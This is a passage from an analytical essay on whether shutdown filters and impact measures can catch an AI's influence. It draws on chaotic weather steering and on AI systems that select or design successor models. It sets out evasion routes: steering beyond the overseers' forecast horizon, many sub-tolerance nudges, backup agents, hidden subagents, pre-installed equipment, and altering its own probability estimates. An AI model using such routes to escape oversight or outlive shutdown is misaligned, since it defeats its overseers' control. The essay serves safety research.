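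A simplified calculation shows why random changes have so little effect. Suppose the starting state consists of 10,000 independent numbers, and the outcome responds in proportion to small changes in them. The most effective change alters each number a little in the helpful direction. A random change of the same overall size alters about half of them in the wrong direction, so most of its effects cancel out. Its typical effect is 1/√10,000, or 1%, of the best change's effect, and the most effective of 1,000 random changes would reach about 3%. Real weather variables depend on one another and affect the outcome less simply, so these figures are only illustrative. But random trials can make a system look much harder to steer than it is for an agent that knows the gradient.

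In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in typhoons. They used gradients from the AI weather model FuXi to find the changes that would most alter a forecast five days later. For Typhoon Chanthu, a change about as large as the usual error in estimates of the current weather moved the forecast track by more than 1,400 km. Random changes of the same size had less effect.

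Pu and colleagues also put the change found with FuXi into WRF, a conventional physics-based model. It moved the typhoon by a similar distance and again altered the forecast more than random changes did. This is good evidence that the change exploited a real sensitivity of the atmosphere and not just a quirk of one AI model. However, Pu and colleagues searched for the largest possible difference, wherever the typhoon ended up. Hakim and Agrawal searched for a change that would bring a storm to a chosen place, which is closer to what a steering agent would do.

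### From a simulated storm to a real one

Hakim and Agrawal say their model's coarse grid is a major weakness. Its points are 2.8 degrees apart, or roughly 300 km, so it can't represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona's central pressure was about 930–935 hPa when the control forecast put it at 976–990 hPa. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting state in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, the storm reached 927 and 929 hPa and arrived within one coarse grid cell of the same place. They haven't yet tested the altered state in a high-resolution conventional model. The altered weather is also unusual, because the forecast trough gets slightly colder than any measurement on record for that date and hour at two nearby weather stations.

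The search also treats one reconstruction of the weather as exact, while a real agent would know the starting state only approximately. This may matter less than it seems, because errors in directions that hardly affect the outcome do little harm. The relevant comparison is between the size of the change and the agent's uncertainty in the directions that do affect the outcome. In the simplified example, a random error as large as the change found by the search would typically have only 1% of that change's effect. Real errors aren't completely random, and some lie in directions where errors grow quickly. Measuring how much they matter would require applying the same change to many plausible starting states and counting how often the storm still reached the target.

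Making the change is a harder problem. The search alters temperature and wind across the whole starting state at once, and no machine can do that. In the experiment on Typhoon Chanthu, Pu and colleagues limited the change to 0.4 m²/s², or 0.4 joules per kilogram. If this is an average over the air above their region of the western Pacific and East Asia, which weighs about 5 × 10¹⁷ kg, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁷ joules, more than half of the electricity the world generates in a day. With a quarter of the energy, the track moved by less than 400 km. Although these changes are small compared with errors in weather measurements, they involve far more energy than a puff of air.

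The AI models' poor handling of very small errors also limits the experiments. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started several forecasts from states that differed by only a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty. They measured the forecasts' spread by the variance of their winds. In Pangu-Weather, this variance roughly tripled in three days. In a detailed physics-based model, it grew much faster, and by then was about 100,000 times as large as in Pangu-Weather. But Pangu-Weather was mostly realistic when the starting differences were as large as today's usual uncertainty.

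Selz and Craig (*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, 2026) repeated the test on six AI models, including NeuralGCM, and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise, which in some cases depended on the type of processor that ran the model. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The forecasts spread apart realistically at scales of 4,000 km and more. At about 400 km, however, the variance in the version of NeuralGCM they tested started at less than a tenth of the expected level and stayed below that level.

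This flaw probably matters little for the Fiona result, because the search made fairly large changes, worked mainly through the jet stream and needed only two days. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, notes that measurement errors currently limit weather forecasts more than the butterfly effect does. The flaw matters much more if an agent wants to choose between tiny disturbances or steer the weather weeks ahead. These models would make such steering look easier than it is, because they leave out most of the growth of other small disturbances.

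### Attempts in the real atmosphere

People tried to weaken real hurricanes long before they could simulate them well. On 16 September 1961, an aircraft flew into the eyewall of Hurricane Esther with eight canisters of silver iodide, which encourages water droplets to freeze. Another aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eyewall. The United States government followed with Project Stormfury, which never confirmed a reliable effect, according to Sawada and colleagues. Hurricanes also strengthen and weaken by themselves, so a few flights couldn't show whether the silver iodide had worked.

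In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and Lall called for an international research programme on controlling extreme weather with small, well-timed pushes. They want to redirect hurricanes by changing the winds that carry them, instead of weakening the storms directly. In a simulation with the AI model Aurora, a single set of pushes at two or three places, seven days before Hurricane Sandy's landfall, moved the storm's track by about 322 km. In another simulation, similar pushes made the Texas freeze of 2021 about 10°C warmer at its coldest.

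The pushes in these simulations were local but strong, warming the air by about 7 to 10°C. Huang and colleagues suggest cloud seeding or lasers as ways to deliver them, but acknowledge that the practical problem remains unsolved. Aurora is also one of the models that failed Selz and Craig's test, and the small-scale errors it misses have more time to matter over seven days than over the two days of the Fiona experiment.

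A 2017 field experiment showed that cloud seeding can produce measurable snowfall, so people can have some local effect on the weather. Moving a storm to a chosen place days later is much harder. Huang and colleagues propose distinguishing an intervention's effect from natural variation by comparing large sets of simulations with and without the pushes. They also point out that redirecting a storm could help one country and harm another, which raises questions of consent and liability.

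### Better forecasts make more effects foreseeable

As forecasts improve, more weather counts as foreseeable. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, AI models now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. In Pu and colleagues' sample of twelve typhoons, five-day track forecasts from the AI model FuXi were off by 272 km on average, compared with 382 km for the European weather centre's operational forecasts. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones.

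The same models also make it easier to search for effective pushes. With a conventional weather model, programmers usually have to write a separate program to calculate gradients, and each search needs so much computing that earlier studies of tropical cyclones were typically limited to less than 48 hours ahead. AI models come with tools for calculating gradients, which let Pu and colleagues search five days ahead. A filter that uses an older forecasting system as its reference predictor would fall behind in both respects.

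## Bringing about successor agents through amplified noise

An agent's small actions can affect which AI systems people build later, just as they can affect where storms land. Of these chaotic effects, those on later AI systems matter most for shutdown. If an agent chooses a small action because of the system it will lead to, a butterfly-effect filter may treat that system as unrelated to the agent and leave it running when the agent stops. How much this matters depends on how much of the later system the agent's choice determined.

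### Accidental, selected and designed successors

Suppose an AI runs for a few years and a laboratory then trains a new system. Without the AI, the laboratory would have ended up with a different one. The new system can depend on the AI in three ways:

- **By accident.** The AI's activity changed some detail of the training, but the AI didn't know what would result.
- **By selection.** The training could have produced many different systems anyway, and the AI chose a small action because it led to this one.
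- **By design.** The AI wrote part of the new system, such as its code or training data.

Accidental dependence is probably very common, because training a neural network magnifies small differences. A network's adjustable numbers, called weights, usually start out random, and a number called the *seed* fixes these starting weights and the other random choices in training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change the computer could represent, led to a substantially different network. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), multiplying one weight by 1.001 made two networks disagree in 5.14% of cases after long training, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

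Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical networks under identical conditions and altered one network in each pair. Changing as little as one weight early in training reliably made the two diverge, while the same change later did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. The distance between the networks didn't grow exponentially, so training doesn't strictly fit the definition of a chaotic system, but early training is similarly sensitive to small changes.

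An AI's network traffic can delay a message in a data centre, alter a rounding error early in someone else's training run, and so change the resulting model. But knowing about the delay would not lead anyone to expect the model to be more or less capable or obedient, so a filter correctly leaves the model out of the AI's footprint.

AI systems already help design their successors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* describes that model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself", because early versions helped debug its training and manage its deployment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

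This kind of influence doesn't rely on noise. A system that contains an AI's code is far more likely to exist if the AI runs, so a comparison of forecasts will normally count it. (Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows that a designed subagent can escape some impact penalties even without chaos.)

Selected successors are harder to classify. The laboratory designed the system and would have trained something like it anyway, but the AI determined which of the possible systems the laboratory got.

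### The information budget

One way to measure the AI's contribution is by how unlikely the result would have been without its choice. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines such a measure for agents in general. Let p be the probability that a random draw from all possible outcomes would be at least as good, by the agent's standards, as the outcome it achieved. The agent's optimisation power is then log₂(1/p) bits. A result that chance would match or beat once in a million draws represents about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

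Now suppose the AI can choose among N small actions, each of which leads to a different candidate system, and that each candidate has a probability p of having a certain trait. Even with perfect foresight, the AI can get the trait only if at least one candidate has it. The probability of that is at most N times p, so

P(trait, if the AI chooses) ≤ N · p.

Choosing among N candidates therefore supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates and about 20 for a million.

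A one-megabyte program contains about 8 million bits. To get one particular program by choosing among random strings of that length, the AI would need about 2 to the power of 8 million candidates, a number with 2.4 million digits. The AI can therefore use noise to select a successor from programs that already exist, but not to generate a particular successor's code from scratch.

The length of a program matters much less if people might have written it anyway. If a team of engineers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a certain program, the AI needs to supply only 10 bits to make sure they do, however long the program is, because the engineers supply the rest.

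An AI that chooses repeatedly can supply more bits. If it chose among 1,000 moments once every second, its choices would add up to 8 million bits in about nine days. But the choices give it control only if it knows what they lead to. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without that information.

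Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example works like the one-bit model of the hurricane. A controller gains one bit of control if it knows which of two equally likely states a system is in, and none otherwise. They also consider a chaotic system in which every available action lets uncertainty grow. A controller that doesn't know the system's state only disturbs it. To write a megabyte through noise, an AI would therefore need millions of bits of accurate information about effects that are extremely hard to foresee.

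Their theorem limits how much uncertainty a controller can remove, but not how useful a piece of information can be. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. An agent that learns the password can send any message through the channel, so it gains much more than 50 bits of influence. In the same way, an AI might select a successor with a few bits and supply the rest of the successor's design by ordinary means. But a filter could then count the AI's contribution to that design.

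### What a few bits can achieve

Selection achieved very little in an experiment on image recognition. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same small network with 10,000 different seeds, so picking the best one amounts to about 13 bits of selection. The average accuracy was 90.02% and the best was 90.83%. When Picard doubled the training time from 30 seconds to a minute, the average over 500 seeds rose to 90.70%. Searching 10,000 seeds took 83 hours and gained only slightly more than training a single network for another 30 seconds.

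Accuracy varied little between Picard's runs, so there was little to gain by choosing among them. Selection can do more when runs fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues took the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones and trained it further with 80 different seeds. Multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data. Some models scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If the models had split evenly between these groups, an agent with perfect foresight would have needed only one bit to get a model that knew the format.

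The choice of seed matters less for larger models. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a model three times the size, every seed scored around or above chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters.

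This is reassuring for skills that large models learn reliably, but skills at the limit of what they can learn may still depend on the seed. The experiments also tested models' abilities, not their goals, and the trait that matters for shutdown might be a tendency to continue an earlier AI's work.

Suppose one candidate in a million has this tendency. An AI with perfect foresight that can choose among 2²⁰ candidates has a 65% chance of getting a successor that has it. With 4.6 million candidates, the chance is 99%. About 22 bits of selection are therefore enough to make nearly certain an outcome that people would normally dismiss as too unlikely.

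But the AI needs extraordinarily accurate forecasts. Suppose one in a million candidates has the trait, and the forecasts flag 99% of the candidates that have it and only 1% of those that don't. Among a million candidates, there will be about 10,000 false alarms and one real case. If the AI picks a flagged candidate at random, the chance that it has the trait is about 1 in 10,000. That is 99 times better than chance, but it provides only 6.6 of the 20 bits the AI needs. To have an even chance of success, the AI would have to flag only about one in a million of the candidates that don't have the trait.

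Picard found the best seeds only by training a network with each one. Doing this a million times with a large model would be enormously expensive, and an AI that could do it would not need to rely on noise. An AI relying on noise would have to predict the result of a training run without carrying it out, and also how its own small action would affect the run.

A successor can also do far more than the few bits used to select it suggest, because it can gather its own information. Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) gives the example of an AI called Clippy that wants a paperclip hidden behind one of 100 doors. Opening one door seals the others. Clippy is about to be put to sleep, but it can first program a robot to open a door, and someone will announce the right door after Clippy falls asleep. A robot that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to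 the announcement always succeeds. That difference is 6.6 bits, which the robot gets from information Clippy never had.

Armstrong suggests defining subagents by how much information they process, on a scale from a robot that opens a random door to one that Clippy controls completely. Armstrong expects this to fail without some further idea. One difficulty appears in another part of the example, where a guard blocks the way. A robot that kills the guard with a neutron bomb needs to process less information than one that persuades the guard to move, so it would rank lower on the scale even though it is more dangerous.

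### Detecting agents by their importance

Someone who examines the new system can't easily tell whether an AI selected it, because every system has some one-in-a-million trait. Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with a random-looking series of coin tosses, which might be exactly what some mind wanted. He answers that assuming a hidden agent makes sense only if it shortens the overall description of events, including the description of what the agent wants.

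Suppose an AI used 20 bits of selection. If it could have had any of 1,000 equally plausible goals, specifying the right one takes 10 bits, leaving 10 bits of evidence that an agent was involved. With a billion such goals, specifying one would take 30 bits, more than the selection provides, so the new system alone would give no good reason to suspect an agent.

In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong proposes looking for whatever in the world matters most for predicting the future. Suppose a predictor that wants to acquire resources receives a full description of the world at one moment, but can pass only a limited amount of this information to a copy of itself that will act in that world. The predictor would almost certainly mention any powerful agent, since the two would compete for resources.

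As Armstrong repeats this for later and later moments, importance concentrates on the events leading up to a powerful AI's creation, and it peaks when the AI starts or escapes. If importance later jumps elsewhere, the AI may have created a subagent. An AI might try to hide by creating many independent subagents, so Armstrong would also look for a strong central source of importance that later spreads out. To find out whether an AI still controls a subagent, one can ask how valuable it would be to change the AI's goals. If the AI has given up control, changing its goals achieves much less.

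Another sign is that facts about an agent and its subagent overlap. A powerful subagent is strong evidence that a powerful agent existed before it, so knowing both facts is worth less than the sum of their separate values. The information budget limits how useful this sign is for selected successors. The overlap can be millions of bits if an AI wrote a megabyte of the new system, but it is at most about 10 bits if the AI selected the system from 1,000 candidates, and practically zero if the dependence is accidental. Tracing jumps in importance would also be misleading, because it would lead back to the laboratory that trained the system.

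Armstrong replies to the hash objection that the atoms lose their importance in a world without the AI. This protects the search as long as importance means usefulness for prediction. But Armstrong also suggests looking for the facts that would be most valuable to change, and chaos undermines that version. Even without the AI, a predictor that could trace every consequence might get what it wanted by moving almost any atom. The version based on prediction is more robust, because the predictor's message could never hold the positions of all the atoms but could mention that a capable AI is trying to bring about a certain kind of successor.

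The predictor would include this only if it had information about what the AI wanted and could foresee. Otherwise it might leave out the AI and include the successor only once it had become powerful. One reader objected that Armstrong's definition identifies powerful things rather than agents specifically. Armstrong accepts that it may misidentify some things as agents, but points out that these would also have to be very important. When an AI selects a successor, the more likely mistake is that the definition identifies the successor but not the AI.

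In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong considers undetectability the most promising approach to subagents, because an AI that must leave no trace would presumably have to remove its subagents. An ideal reasoner who knew the AI's goal could detect 20 bits of selection, since the result might be up to a million times as probable if the AI had run, but a human investigator who had to guess the goal might find nothing suspicious.

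### The backup-agent problem

Comparing the world with and without an agent can also miss an effect that doesn't involve noise. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing the *backup-agent problem*, in which two AIs share a task and either would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each AI calculates that the result would be almost the same without it, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, even though their combined impact may be enormous.

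Let a be 1 if the first AI acts and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the second. The task gets done if

Y = a OR b,

which is 1 unless both bits are 0. When both AIs act, changing either bit alone makes no difference, but changing both does. In the XOR model of the hurricane, by contrast, changing the agent's bit alone was always enough.

The same problem can affect shutdown. Suppose either AI would build the same successor if the other did nothing. When people shut down the first AI, they compare the actual world with one in which it never ran. The successor exists and behaves the same way in both, so it is not part of the first AI's footprint. For the same reason, it is not part of the second's. Shutting down both AIs by applying the definition to each in turn would therefore leave the successor running.

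People could instead compare the actual world with one in which neither AI ran, but they would first have to know that the two AIs are connected, which is what the footprint was supposed to reveal. Testing every possible group quickly becomes impractical, because even 30 AI systems can form more than a billion groups.

Arbital adds that an AI might create the situation itself by building a backup during its first task. The backup needn't count as extra impact then, because the two AIs together carry out the same steps the first would have carried out alone. When the second task begins, the backup already exists, so each AI again appears to have almost no impact. Designers could make the AI consider how building a backup affects later tasks, but an AI that tries to reduce its measured impact over many tasks might also influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

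When an AI selects a successor, a laboratory that would have trained some new system anyway is a similar kind of backup. Whether the AI's choice then seems to matter depends on how precisely one describes the result. The laboratory would have produced a capable model without the AI, but almost certainly not one with the one-in-a-million trait.

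## Whether defining influence by predictability closes the gap

One proposed repair for the loophole is to count every effect that a forecaster could foresee and discount the rest. In Arbital's example, a lightning strike that an AI knows it will cause counts, but the AI's unknown effects on future hurricanes don't. Arbital also raises the concern that this repair confuses the map with the territory. Whether an effect is foreseeable depends on what the forecaster knows, so the same hurricane can count for one forecaster and not for another.

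To state the patch exactly, let P stand for the reference predictor's probabilities, π for the agent's policy, β for the baseline and ε for a small tolerance. An outcome o belongs to the agent's influence if

|P(o | π) − P(o | β)| > ε.

For shutdown, a typical outcome would be that a certain kind of system exists and pursues a certain goal. The order to shut down covers that system if the predictor considers this outcome clearly more likely with the agent than without it.

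Suppose an agent causes one hurricane by accident and aims another, using knowledge of the weather that its overseers lack. If influence is defined by predictability, whether each hurricane counts as the agent's influence depends on which predictor the definition uses.

| Reference predictor | Accidental hurricane | Aimed hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| The overseers | Discounted | Discounted, unless they know that the agent is aiming |
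| An ideal reasoner who knows the exact state of a deterministic world | Counted | Counted |
| An ideal reasoner in a world with true randomness | Discounted once randomness has erased the agent's effect | Counted |
| The agent | Discounted | Counted |

### The case for discounting what nobody can foresee

Philosophers have discussed a similar fix for human decisions. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes who is born later, and what those people do with their lives will matter far more than the help. Greaves argues that such effects neither fade with time nor cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to make the world better or worse by the same amount, their total behaves like a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. After a million effects, the total is typically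 about 800 times as large as a single effect.

Nobody can know, then, whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best, but Greaves thinks people can still make a reasonable choice. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore the dictator, because the possibility adds nothing to the difference in expected value between the two actions. Only foreseeable effects make a difference, and Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if a person has clear reason to think it more likely after one action than after another, even if it is very unlikely either way.

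This reasoning supports discounting accidental effects, but it doesn't excuse an agent that has evidence about which story is true, because the two stories are no longer equally plausible to that agent and the dictator is a foreseeable effect.

Even without such evidence, the equal probabilities need some justification. The philosopher James Lenman objected that they depend on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. Greaves gives the example of a shelf of single-coloured books. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the next book has a 1/2 chance of being red, but if they are ten different colours, the chance is 1/10. Greaves replies that a restricted version of the principle must still hold in clear cases, such as helping the old lady. *Consequentialism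 and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) takes the less confident view that nobody can defend the principle independently, but practical reasoning can't do without it.

Greaves also describes cases in which no restricted version helps. Charities that distribute bednets save children from malaria, which changes the size of the population. Serious arguments exist both that a larger population would do good and that it would do harm, and the two sides are not symmetrical. Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person in this position has a set of probability estimates instead of one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

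The patch has trouble with complex cases because its formula requires a single P. If a predictor's estimates differ on whether an AI made an outcome more likely, the designers could count the effect when any estimate shows a difference, or only when all of them do. Counting it when any estimate does may include many effects the AI never intended. Requiring all of them to show a difference could let an AI act on the estimate it trusts most. An AI that works in an economy for years will probably meet many such cases because, unlike a wingbeat, its work gives a predictor reasons to expect particular effects on wages or research.

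### If the overseers make the forecasts

If influence is measured using the overseers' forecasts, an AI can't make its influence look smaller by corrupting its own beliefs. But the measure misses any effect that the AI foresees and the overseers don't. Suppose the overseers' weather model is useful for ten days and the AI's for twelve. The AI can then steer storms eleven or twelve days ahead without adding to its measured influence. Giving the overseers the same model isn't enough if the AI has better measurements to put into it.

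However, the overseers don't have to match the AI's knowledge to predict the outcome. A spectator who can't predict a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Similarly, overseers who know that an AI has the goal of causing a hurricane on the industrial coast, and is good at steering the weather, can predict a hurricane there without knowing which setting of the cooling fans will cause it.

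To predict an AI's effects, overseers need to know what it wants and how good its forecasts are. In the one-bit model, a hurricane hits the city if the agent's bit differs from a hidden coin. Overseers who think the agent can only guess will predict a 50% chance of a hurricane, even if the agent has found a way to read the coin correctly 90% of the time. Their forecasts therefore work best against an AI whose goals and abilities they already understand, and such an AI is the least likely to be steering in secret.

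### If an ideal reasoner makes the forecasts

The AI would have no such advantage over an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and all the AI's information. But if the world is deterministic and the reasoner knows its exact state, it assigns every outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The two probabilities in the formula then differ for every outcome that happens only with the AI or only without it. The definition therefore counts the whole counterfactual footprint again, including the shipping company that a stranger founds eighty years later.

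Computing power alone would not have this effect. A reasoner with only today's weather measurements would still lose track of a storm after some time, because chaos magnifies whatever the measurements missed.

Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI estimate the ideal reasoner's conclusions, but that estimate can also restore the footprint. Even an AI that has no idea where a hurricane will strike can be almost certain that a fully informed reasoner would name different places depending on whether the AI runs. If the AI has to keep the expected difference between those answers small, it can do almost nothing that disturbs the air.

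True randomness would change the result. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, the philosopher Derek Shiller measures an action's effect by its *probability shift*, which is half the sum of the sizes of the changes in all the outcomes' probabilities. If a way of tossing a fair coin makes it land heads 60% of the time, the probability of heads rises by 0.1 and the probability of tails falls by 0.1, so the shift is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

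Shiller illustrates how such shifts disappear with two biased coins. One lands heads 98% of the time and the other lands tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them. If it lands the way it usually does, the same coin is used for the next toss, and if not, the other coin is. After n tosses, the chance that the last toss matches the first coin's bias is

1/2 + (0.96^n)/2.

This is 83% after 10 tosses and about 51% after 100, so the choice of the first coin has almost stopped mattering.

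Shiller argues that routine actions are like the choice of the first coin. Each leaves open an enormous number of possible futures, and these sets of futures resemble each other much as two very large random samples from the same population do. Shiller estimates that if one truly random event per person per month could send history down either of two paths, then after about four years there would be more possible futures than sociologically different ways for the next 10,000 years to go.

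In such a world an ideal reasoner would come close to the right verdicts. It would discount accidental effects once enough random events had intervened. An AI couldn't aim beyond that point either, since nobody can know the result of a truly random event in advance. But if someone puts the heads coin back after every toss, the last toss lands heads 98% of the time, however many tosses there are. A successor that keeps correcting its course has a similar effect, so randomness doesn't erase its influence and the ideal reasoner would count it.

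However, Shiller leaves open whether truly random events exist. Randomness also takes time to weaken an early event's influence. After ten tosses, the first coin still matters a great deal, and an ideal reasoner would likewise count many accidental changes to next week's weather as influence.

### If the agent makes the forecasts

The best argument for using the agent's own forecasts is that an agent can't aim at something if it believes that none of its actions makes any difference to it. The argument has four premises:

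- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, according to its own probabilities.
- Actions differ in value to the agent only through the outcomes they may lead to.
- The filter uses the same probabilities as the agent.
- The filter covers every outcome that the agent cares about.

Let u(o) be the value the agent gives to outcome o. The expected value of an action a is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

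where the sum runs over all outcomes. If the agent gives each outcome the same probability after every available action, all the actions have the same expected value. The agent might pick one at random or out of habit, but it has no reason to prefer one because of where it leads. An agent that steers must therefore give at least one outcome different probabilities after different actions. A filter that uses the agent's probabilities can see this difference.

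Greaves's defence of ignoring unforeseeable effects is the closest published argument to the indifference argument. Both use the same mathematics, but Greaves's conclusion is about how people should compare actions, while the indifference argument's conclusion is about what an agent can do on purpose.

The argument also survives a small tolerance. If S is the probability shift between two actions, their expected values can differ by at most

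(highest u − lowest u) · S.

If the agent scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and the filter ignores shifts of up to 0.01, the agent can expect to gain at most one point from any single choice the filter ignores.

In the one-bit model, the filter would count an agent's choice if the agent had seen the coin, even if it didn't care about hurricanes. Most people would probably welcome that, because an AI that knows it is about to send a hurricane into a city should take this into account whatever its goal.

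### Whether competent agents need forecasts

The first premise assumes that an agent has probabilities and acts on them. A neural network that has learned by trial and error may not contain anything its designers would recognise as a forecast. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices alone.

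Their method works roughly as follows. Suppose a machine succeeds 30% of the time. Someone offers a robot a choice between two goals:

- press the red button, then run the machine 100 times and have it succeed at most k times
- press the blue button, then run the machine 100 times and have it succeed more than k times

A competent robot presses blue if k is 10 and red if k is 50. It switches when k is close to 30, which shows that its behaviour depends on a success rate of about 30%, even if the robot doesn't contain that number in any obvious form.

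For an agent that always does as well as possible on goals with up to n parts, the error in a recovered probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/(n − 1)).

For p = 0.3, the error is at most about 0.065 when n is 101 and about 0.0065 when n is 10,001. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. An agent can't avoid learning a model by randomising, though doing so makes the recovered model less accurate.

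These proofs support the first premise well for capable, general agents, but less well for the cases that matter most here. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, the possible error with n = 10,001 is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues therefore note that an agent may never have to learn about rare events, and a successor with a one-in-a-million trait is such an event. They also assume a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can try the same thing repeatedly, whereas the weather never returns to exactly the same state.

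The result also doesn't hold for *myopic* agents, which optimize only for the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities in its world.

### Habits that training selects

Training might therefore give an agent a habit that steers outcomes, even though the agent never represents the habit's effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a related problem in content recommendation systems. The content a system shows can change its users' tastes or drive some users away, which changes the data the system receives later. A system can score better by changing its users than by serving them. In the paper's toy simulation, systems with strong meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts how a system learns, improved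 their scores this way. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, both sometimes failed simple tests for this behaviour, but passed when Krueger and colleagues applied a countermeasure.

In the one-bit model, a habit could steer through chaos. Suppose the agent has a sensor that reads the coin correctly 60% of the time, and training rewards the agent whenever the hurricane hits. If the agent chooses the opposite of the sensor's reading, the hurricane hits 60% of the time, so training will tend to strengthen that habit. The agent needs no belief about hurricanes, and someone who looked for one might find a forecast that the hurricane is 50% likely whichever bit the agent chooses.

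But training can only strengthen a habit that keeps working. It takes about 100 trials to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence, and about 40,000 to distinguish 50.5% from 50%. Only a few dozen hurricanes form in a year, and the same wingbeat has a different effect each time. So this gap is probably small for storms and larger where an agent gets fast feedback many times a day, as it does when trying to influence users or prices.

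### Small tolerances add up

The limit on what an agent can gain applies to each choice separately, so the problem of the 10,000 evenly balanced contests remains. An agent that raises its side's chance in each contest from 50% to 50.5% stays well within a tolerance of 0.01, but it raises the expected number of wins by 50, or one standard deviation.

In general, if an agent adds ε to its chances in each of n even contests, it moves the expected total by

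2ε√n

standard deviations. Accidental pushes go in both directions, so most of their effects cancel, and their total grows only with √n. Deliberate pushes all go the same way, so their total grows with n. A stricter tolerance only makes the agent work harder: if each nudge has to be ten times smaller, the agent needs a hundred times as many contests to have the same effect.

A tolerance of zero is impractical, because no agent can estimate its effects exactly. The designers could instead limit the sum of all the probability shifts the agent foresees. Nudging 10,000 contests by 0.005 each would add up to 50, so a limit of 1 would allow only 200 such nudges. Accidental effects would add almost nothing to the sum, because the agent foresees no shift in either direction.

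Defining influence by predictability doesn't help if the nudges come from many different AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, but call this a patch for one issue. Indifference removes a reason for the AIs to cooperate, but 10,000 AIs with the same goal don't need to cooperate if each can nudge the contest in front of it.

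### Preparing now to steer later

An agent can also prepare to steer before it knows which outcome it will want. Suppose it would benefit from a hurricane hitting the port a rival uses next month and, as far as it knows, that port is equally likely to be any of 50. It installs the sensors and machinery it would need to aim the storm once it learns which port the rival will use.

The agent assigns each port a 1/50 chance of being hit, with or without the equipment. A filter that checks the ports one at a time therefore detects no effect. But if the agent can aim perfectly, the equipment raises the chance that the hurricane hits *the rival's port* from 1/50 to 1. The fourth premise requires the filter to cover this outcome, because it is the one the agent cares about.

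Even then, the filter has to compare whole policies. If it compares "install the equipment and then do nothing" with "do nothing", the equipment runs in neither forecast and the chance stays at 1/50. Such a filter could still count the steering when the agent switches the equipment on, if its forecasts are updated by then. But if a successor switches it on, the original agent may no longer be running, so its filter would have no choice to evaluate.

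The baseline also has to stay fixed. If a filter only measures how far each action changes what the agent already expects, an agent that has always planned to aim the hurricane will show no change as it carries out the plan, because its expectations included the hurricane from the start.

### Reading the agent's beliefs

The third premise requires the filter to use the probabilities that guide the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI calculates its own impact penalty, using its own method of estimating probabilities, and ask what would happen if it changed that method. They are not fully reassured by the possible reply that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions had the same commitment.

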